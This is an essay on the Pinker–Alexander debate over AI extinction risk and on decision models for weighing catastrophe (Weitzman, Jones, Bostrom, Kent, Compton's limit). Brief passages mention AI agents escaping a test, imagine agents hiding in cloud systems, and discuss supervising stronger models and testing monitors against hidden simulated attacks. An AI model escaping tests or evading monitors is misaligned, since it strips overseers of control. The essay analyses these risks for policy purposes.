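Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable, then addressed his arguments in order. Pinker answered at far greater length on 23 November.

Pinker and Alexander disagree most directly about intelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He accuses believers of treating intelligence as a quantity that grows from animals to people to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Alexander replies that he doesn't need such a theory. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent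 still, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. A model that translates better also writes better sonnets and forecasts better, and psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, rats and other primates.

Alexander is more convincing about progress, and "perfect omniscience" fails the first question because his argument needs only an AI that is better than people. But he is overconfident in saying it requires "nothing more complicated" than rising intelligence. Rising intelligence would produce a very capable machine, but he still has to show that the machine would have dangerous goals and could defeat people who opposed it. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* makes this complaint about Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas depends on humans. The comparison makes listeners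 picture helplessness before anyone has explained which abilities would cause it. And if knowledge comes only from experiment, as Pinker says, a more intelligent machine may still have to wait for experimental results.

Each man also misdescribed his opponent. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker quotes the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone, and gives Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction. He then says that although Alexander has not offered dates, the most likely year in *AI 2027* is 2027, about six weeks away. But the killings in that passage take place in mid-2030. *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of the powerful AI, so a hurried reader of Pinker would think the scenario places the killings three years earlier than it does.

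Alexander accused Pinker of having believed, at each stage, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. Part of his evidence is Pinker's remark in 2023 that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially", but a person can doubt exponential improvement and still expect AI to improve a lot. Alexander also called Pinker stubborn ten days after Pinker had admitted underestimating language models.

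They also disagree about insults. Alexander says Pinker has claimed, or "boosted" others who claimed, that people fear AI because they are male or lead unconventional lives. Pinker replies that he never called Alexander names. Both statements could be true, because a person can repost an insult without writing it. But Pinker's claim to have attacked only ideas is hard to reconcile with his 2023 comments about a community's bad habits.

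Rudeness makes criticism less persuasive. In the discussion *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, one reader praised an earlier attack on Pinker for tracing quotations he had taken out of context, but thought it too uncharitable to persuade anyone. In a passage that Stafforini collects in *Steven Pinker*, Alexander told readers to stop asking whether Pinker deserved respect and to treat him as "a black box" that produces arguments to evaluate.

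Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their heated exchange suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants it banned. They differ over speed, since Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI development, and over numbers. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points". That's a fair joke about precision, but "preposterous" is also an estimate, and it is harder to dispute because it has no number attached.

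The notes to *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast with Pinker, appeared four days after his essay and included the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Alexander's side had been answering "it doesn't have to" for years.

### Where the caricatures come from

A misaligned goal can't be photographed, so editors illustrate articles about AI risk with other images, which readers see before they reach the argument. The magazine Quillette illustrated Pinker's November essay with a riveted metal robot from 1934, and his September letter with a painting of a civilisation collapsing into fire.

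Labels can mislead in a similar way. "Doomer" covers both Yudkowsky, who is close to certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, who thinks extinction within a decade is more than 10% likely. Someone who refutes Yudkowsky's near-certainty can seem to have refuted Hubinger too, although a 10% risk of extinction would still be the most important fact about AI. "Sceptic" is just as loose, covering people who think AI is a bubble and people like Kaplan, who thinks AI may already be generally intelligent.

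The most extreme member of a group attracts the most attention. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The attacker had posted about 30 messages in an online forum run by Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, an episode hosted by Liron Shapira, himself a member of Pause AI, the investor Steven Balik blamed Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, as they enforce other agreements, with the threat of force. Critics can attack that proposal as frightening, but he was not calling for private people to burn down houses. During the episode Shapira attempted Caplan's test by stating Balik's case for him, and according to his own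 notes, he passed.

Attacks on motives are popular because people can make them without knowing anything about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, complained in October that opponents of regulation were mainly attacking the people and groups who work on AI safety, above all effective altruists. He also made a claim about the opponents' own motives, saying they were doing this to polarise the public.

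People worried about AI dismiss sceptics in the same way when they call them greedy or in denial. Some sceptics do have money at stake, but Pinker, Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor don't earn their living by selling AI models, and most of them want more control over the companies that do. "Denial" is an even poorer argument, because it can be said of any sceptic, right or wrong. It could be said of someone who has read Carlsmith's report and lowered two of his six probabilities for reasons she can state, so it isn't evidence against her view.

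Sceptics are not generally complacent either. Brown calls AI a threat to civilisation while denying that it will become superhuman. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the television coverage of Coxon's resignation with an essay called *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. Yet in 2023 he had told the United States Senate that AI needed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. His title rejects only human extinction by 2030, so a person could agree with it and still fear permanent disempowerment by 2050 or a cyberattack next year.

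### Asteroids and false alarms

People who fear AI sometimes point out that experts once laughed at other dangers that turned out to be real, and asteroids are their best example. In the 18th century many scholars dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasants' tales, until thousands fell near the French town of L'Aigle in 1803 and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot collected the evidence. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and about a decade later geologists identified the crater in Mexico. Astronomers who wanted money to look for dangerous asteroids still complained of a "giggle factor". In 1994 a broken comet hit Jupiter as astronomers watched through telescopes, and it left dark marks as wide as the Earth. NASA soon set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft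 into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

But people have also laughed at alarms that deserved it, and taken seriously some that proved wrong.

| Alarm | Proposed mechanism | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Halley's comet, 1910 | Poisonous gas in its tail would kill everyone | The gas was far too thin to hurt anybody |
| First atomic test, 1945 | The explosion would set the atmosphere on fire | Physicists calculated beforehand that it would not |
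| Mass starvation, 1968 | Population would outgrow the food supply, and hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s | New crops and better farming raised harvests, and famines killed far fewer |

Ridicule is very weak evidence about whether a warning is true. Having a mechanism isn't enough to show that it is true either, because each of these alarms had one. It matters more whether anyone can check the mechanism before the disaster.

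In 1945, physicists could calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) explains that two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium and release energy, so the question was whether the reaction would keep itself going. Physicists understood the laws involved well, and the calculation showed a satisfactory margin of safety. No one can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, which counts equally against people who are confident of doom and people who cite 1945 as a reason to relax.

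The famine warning is closer to the case of AI, because what people did next affected the outcome. The biologist Paul Ehrlich issued it by extending a trend, and he underestimated how farmers and plant breeders would respond. People who warn about AI may be making the same mistake about governments and engineers. But the new crops came from people who had taken hunger seriously and worked on it for decades.

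The risk from asteroids became a routine subject because astronomers could measure it. In February 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1%, the highest ever recorded for an object of its size, then fell almost to zero within days as telescopes refined its orbit. Astronomers published the estimate as it rose and fell, and few people accused them of belonging to a cult or seeking profit. The July break-in was a smaller event than the comet hitting Jupiter, since it showed agents escaping from a test and nothing like a takeover. AI researchers would come closer to the astronomers' position if outsiders could repeat the same tests on every new model and publish the results whatever they showed.

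## Deciding how much weight a possible catastrophe should carry

The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth peaked at 3.1%, close to the 3% chance of extinction from AI that the median AI expert gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The two risks shouldn't carry equal weight, because the asteroid could have destroyed a city at most. A risk's weight in a decision should depend on its probability, what people could lose, and what they can do about it.

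### Expected loss and what it leaves out

The simplest method is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that everyone dies means 83 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% means about 32 million. These figures are averages, so a 1% risk means that everyone dies in one of 100 equally likely futures and nobody dies in the other 99.

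In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) applied this method to the fear that the collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. One group of physicists had reassured the public with a calculation that the chance was below two in 100 million. With about six billion people then alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. These were upper limits, not estimates, and physicists had separate theoretical reasons to think the danger was far smaller. But the limits alone were much less reassuring than they looked, since no laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people.

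A count of expected deaths ignores timing. Someone who dies in a catastrophe next year may lose decades of life, whereas most of today's adults will be dead by 2095 anyway. The count also ignores future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the surviving 1% could have descendants for a very long time. Official risk assessments rarely put any value on those descendants, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

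The count also leaves out what people gain by taking the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with you and your two closest relatives in the back. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But if one of your relatives were bleeding to death on the way to hospital, you might accept the same 1%. The driver at least asks his passengers, while most of the people an AI company puts at risk have no say.

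Finally, a large expected loss doesn't show that any particular action is worthwhile. A law that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.3 million expected lives, but one that drove the same research to a less careful country might lead to more deaths. So anyone who argues for a policy because the stakes are enormous still has to show how much it would lower the risk.

### Why irreversibility matters

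People have usually made technologies safe by learning from accidents. That can work for AI as long as the accidents are small enough to survive, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and people who had permanently lost control couldn't use what they learned. When a mistake can't be undone, it is worth putting more effort into finding out beforehand whether you are about to make it.

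Suppose a company has a new system that is 95% likely to be safe. The company can launch it now or wait a year for a test that reliably shows whether it is safe. A safe system brings benefits worth 100 if launched now and 95 if launched in a year. Launching an unsafe system is a disaster worth −1,000.

| | Launch now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| A failure is irreversible and costs 1,000 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 | 0.95 × 95 = 90.25 |
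| People can undo a failure at a cost of 50 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5 | 0.95 × 95 = 90.25 |

Launching now looks attractive in both rows because its expected value is positive, but in the first row waiting is worth twice as much. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value". Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), cited by Charles Jones of Stanford, likewise show that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its costs are irreversible.

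The numbers in the table are invented. The advantage of waiting depends on the company learning something during the year. If the year produced no useful test, the company would face the same 5% risk with smaller benefits, and waiting would be worth only 40.25. A pause in AI development therefore needs a plan for what researchers will try to learn during it.

Precautions can be hard to reverse too. An agency with the power to monitor every large data centre might keep that power after the danger had passed. The proposal *Radical Optionality* is meant to avoid premature commitments of either kind. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that its abilities and dangers are deeply uncertain, and that governments will inevitably have to oversee it somehow. It therefore argues that governments should prepare for a broad range of scenarios. A government that can inspect a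 dangerous system and has the legal authority to stop it can still decide later to let it run.

### Extreme tails and precaution

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how the worst outcomes can dominate the expected loss, even when they are very unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as you include rarer and larger disasters. If the chances instead fell a hundredfold at each step, all the possibilities after the first would together add only about $11 billion.

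Statisticians say the first set of risks has a fat tail. Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that uncertainty about how a system behaves can itself produce a fat tail, because people with little data can't rule out extremes. In his model, the harm also grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero, so society should be willing to give up almost everything to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe.

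Another climate economist, William Nordhaus, objected that the result holds only under special conditions, above all that the loss has no upper limit. The loss from extinction does have a limit if we count only people now alive. If each life is worth $10 million, a figure American regulators use, the deaths of 8.3 billion people come to $83,000 trillion. Multiplying that by a small enough probability still gives a modest number. So Weitzman's work doesn't justify unlimited spending to prevent a catastrophe, but it does show that a decision can depend mostly on the probability and value someone gives to the worst outcomes, which are the numbers people know least about.

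One alternative to such calculations is a strong precautionary rule, which forbids an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also prevent an engineered pandemic that would have killed everyone. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats to humanity, and to raise it otherwise. If the other threats amount to 0.1% a year, for example, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

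Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, which he developed in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under this principle, regulators should at least take the expected loss seriously, even when the catastrophe is unlikely. They may also pay more than the expected loss to guard against it. Homeowners do the same when they pay, for example, $1,000 a year to insure a $400,000 house against a 0.2% chance of destruction, which is an expected loss of $800. When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thinks regulators may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that it doesn't cost too much.

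That last rule helps little if extinction is the worst outcome of every option. Someone deciding between building superintelligence and banning it still has to judge which choice makes extinction more likely. The insurance version is more useful because it allows rough probabilities and explains why a cautious government might spend more on AI safety than the expected loss alone would justify.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

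Some philosophers worry that this reasoning lets anyone win an argument by making the stakes large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far greater reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger increases the reward until even a minuscule chance of it has a higher expected value than the wallet. If Pascal goes by expected value, he hands over the wallet.

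Most estimates in the AI debate are far higher than the mugger's chances. The chance of rolling a double six with two dice is about 2.8%, and people regularly plan for events that unlikely. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% can therefore support strong precautions even if she cares only about her own family. The objection has more force against someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion but justifies precautions by counting trillions of future people.

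The problem can also return when one person decides what to do. Suppose a donation lowers a 5% risk by one in a billion. The donor will almost certainly make no difference, although the expected benefit is about eight lives. A single vote in a large election has a similarly small chance of deciding it, and few people think voters are making the same mistake as the mugger's victim. But voters know roughly how votes produce a result. A donor should ask for comparable evidence that her money would reduce the risk at all, because a one-in-a-billion chance is as easy to invent as the mugger's reward.

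Thorstad raises a deeper doubt about the value of the distant future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is high should often expect less benefit from reducing it. Suppose every century carries a 20% chance of extinction. Humanity can then expect to last about five centuries, so removing all of this century's risk gains 20% of five centuries, or one century. If the risk were 1%, humanity could expect to last 100 centuries, and removing this century's risk would gain 1% of that, again one century. On these assumptions, making this century perfectly safe is worth one extra century of human life whatever the level of risk, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one.

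The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. If humanity faces a 20% risk now and only 0.01% in each later century, it can expect to last 10,000 centuries once it gets through this one, so removing the present risk is worth 2,000 centuries. Some people who fear AI believe this, because they expect a well-aligned superintelligence to protect humanity from later dangers. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good enough evidence for such a long period of safety, and he is right that the belief needs its own defence. However, the case for acting on a risk of several per cent doesn't depend on this belief, because protecting the people already alive is reason enough to act.

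### How much to spend: Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (March 2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what those people should pay for their own safety. American regulators value a life at $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the country's annual output per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares the AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response by reducing economic activity, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

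His model has a typical person who divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. She values only her own remaining life. Jones's main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Each full year of national output that people spend removes half of whatever removable risk is left.
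- Extra consumption matters less to people the more they already have.

Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of output, so the removable half of the risk shrinks to about a third of its original size (0.5^1.58 ≈ 0.33). The total risk falls from 1% to about 0.67%:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.33 ≈ 0.67%

The next table shows how the result changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

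| Changed assumption | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

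With his other assumptions unchanged, that point comes at a risk of about 0.24% for the decade. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% covered the whole period to 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% per decade, at which Jones's selfish citizen would spend nothing. Tripling the value of survival, as in the last row of the table, would lower the cut-off only to about 0.08%. The deadline attached to an estimate can therefore change the model's result from spending a sixth of national output to spending nothing.

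The least certain assumption is how much safety money can buy, and we have no experience of what spending a year of national output would achieve. Even 15.8% of output would be more than $13,000 per American each year, and there aren't enough trained researchers to use such a sum well. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, but his work gives good grounds for spending much more if the risk this decade is around 1%. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%.

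These calculations take the arrival of AI for granted. In later slides, Jones (2025) returned to the question of whether to build it, supposing that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people however rich they are, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If each doubling is worth much less as they get richer, which is the more usual assumption, the limit falls to 2% or less, because the extra income adds too little to their welfare to justify a greater chance of death. But if AI also halves the death rate from disease, even these people should accept a risk of about 25%. So an economist who accepts a large extinction risk may be relying mainly on AI's medical benefits and very little on growth.

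### When to build: Bostrom's model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the medical argument much further. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her immediately, but she will die without it. Even without AI, about 170,000 people die every day, or 83 million every 16 months.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

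(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After a year it is 18%, so the chance of a successful launch has risen from 80% to 82%. But with 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people have died in the meantime. The share of today's people who survive both the wait and the launch is 0.82 × 0.975, or just under 80%, so a full year's wait gains nothing. Bostrom finds that the best delay is about eight months. He calculates others in the same way:

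| How fast the risk falls | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

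Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings progress on safety, and if that progress is fast, the wait can be short. The answers also depend on how much people value distant years of life. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, nobody should ever launch a system whose 50% risk of catastrophe isn't falling. Centuries of extra life are then worth much less, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost in full.

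Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once people can study the actual system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing the system widely. He also considers safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and finds that the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. Such tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

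He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. It could drive research into secret military programmes. And if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

Häggström, who knows Bostrom's work well and admires some of it, calls the case for haste "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. The most important objection is that the model counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the question of what would be best for future generations as well to other work. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that once future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. At today's death rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay, whereas extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent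 the lives of everyone who might have come later. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom apparently wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach.

Even for existing people, the result depends on a huge medical benefit that nobody has demonstrated. Bostrom grants that if ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, slowed ageing first, it could be reasonable to wait far longer. For example, if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, he thinks a launch 50 years from now might make sense. He doesn't estimate how likely that is. His model also assumes that every survivor benefits, so it leaves out permanent disempowerment. An early launch would put everyone at risk, although the old and sick have more to gain from it than the young and healthy.

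Bostrom's advice to hurry is compatible with Jones's advice to spend money on reducing the risk. If spending cut the risk by half each year instead of by a tenth, a world that faced a 20% risk should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months, and it would launch a much safer system. Bostrom's conclusion gives no weight to future generations, and people who accept it should explain why. Those who reject it should say which of his inputs they would change.

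### Acting without an agreed probability

Governments have to act while people still disagree about all these inputs. They can choose measures that are worth having whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 20%. Suppose a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA costs $1 billion and is expected to prevent $2 billion of damage from ordinary outbreaks. It would pay for itself even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. By contrast, the value of a $100 billion programme that would be useful only in an AI catastrophe depends entirely on the disputed probability.

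Narayanan and Kapoor build their policy around such measures. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and centre their approach to catastrophic risk on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their May 2026 essay, also for the institute, they give examples such as rewards for people who report software flaws, help for schools and hospitals that can't defend their own networks, and tests in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in the controls.

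The same essay argues that governments should demand stronger justification for more drastic measures when they restrict people because of harms that haven't yet happened, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. A ban on releasing powerful models could do all three. The essay recalls that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information online. The government also tried to restrict encryption, which later made online banking possible.

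They add that restricting access to AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. If one breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a country that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

This is a persuasive case for resilience against cyberattacks and most biological attacks, because people can repair the damage afterwards. The case is weaker for a capable system that has escaped everyone's control, since a hospital with better software could still be helpless if an AI controlled the power grid. Resilience also works only if people survive to recover. It makes more sense as a first layer of defence than as a substitute for controls on the systems that could do irreversible harm. Delaying the spread of such a system by a few months would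 also be worthwhile if defenders used the time.

Planners can also set probabilities aside and prepare for a severe but believable event. In a 2026 essay for Breakthrough Journal, two sceptics of p(doom) complain that debates about AI focus on extinction and neglect more plausible disasters. They point out that a nuclear war caused by AI would be unthinkable even if it left survivors.

Britain's National Risk Register already works in roughly this way. For each danger, officials discard the highly unlikely versions of the event and describe the worst plausible one that remains, which they call the "reasonable worst-case scenario". In the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. A scenario gives hospitals and local authorities something definite to prepare for. For AI, officials might imagine a group of agents that stays hidden in several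 cloud companies for a week while hospitals and banks lose their computer systems.

The method prepares people well for disasters that a country can survive, but it can miss existential ones. Officials discard the most extreme versions at the start. The register's highest category for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed everybody.

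The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers some of what such registers miss. It names loss of control as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies that sign must decide beforehand what risk they would accept, usually in terms of what a model can do, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This doesn't require agreement about p(doom). But signing is voluntary, and the companies write their own criteria, so a company under pressure has a reason to make them lenient.

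### Setting a limit in advance

A stricter approach would set the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe before anyone builds the system. The best-known precedent comes from the first atomic bomb. In a 1959 magazine interview, the writer Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Some newspapers in 2025 misreported the limit as one in three million, which is nine times as strict.

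Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. The surviving analysis of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere argues from physics that it wouldn't, and gives no probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so he may well have thought that three in a million was roughly the highest acceptable risk in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size would have meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

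The scientists at the first test were also poor judges of their own safety. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected an explosion of about one kiloton and watched from a mound of earth five miles away. The actual yield was 18.6 kilotons.

Kent proposes that society should agree on acceptable limits well before a risky experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it. As an example of what can happen otherwise, he cites the first version of a safety report on the Brookhaven collider, which described an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists removed the phrase after he criticised it. Kent calculates, by comparison with official policy on radiation, that the acceptable limit should be about one in 10¹⁵ per year, even without valuing future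 lives.

In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that each AI company should follow Compton's example and calculate its "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He says it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He thinks that if several companies had to publish these figures, they would come under political pressure to agree on safety standards. His own calculation gave 90% for a highly advanced AI, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

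That calculation comes from work in which Tegmark and his students had weaker language models supervise stronger ones in simple games, such as debates and a search for hidden flaws in code. They estimated that when the supervised system was 400 Elo points stronger, supervision would succeed in 9% to 52% of cases, depending on the game. The results are useful evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. But nobody knows how well these games represent the control of a real superintelligence, so the 90% figure has far weaker support than the reassurance of 1945, which rested on nuclear physics.

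A strict numerical limit would currently amount to a ban. As an earlier example showed, even a safety argument that is 99% likely to be sound can leave a risk of about 0.05%, however small a risk the company has calculated. That is more than 160 times Compton's limit. People who want a ban may welcome this, but they should defend the limit as a ban instead of presenting it as a test that companies could pass.

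Limits on things people can measure would be easier to enforce than limits on the probability of catastrophe. A regulator could hide 1,000 simulated attacks in a company's records and require its monitors to catch at least 999 before the company may train a more capable system. Failing the test would be a clear reason to stop, whatever probability of catastrophe the regulator and the company believed in. The test wouldn't show that this probability was below one in 1,000, though, because a real attack might be harder to spot than any of the simulated ones.
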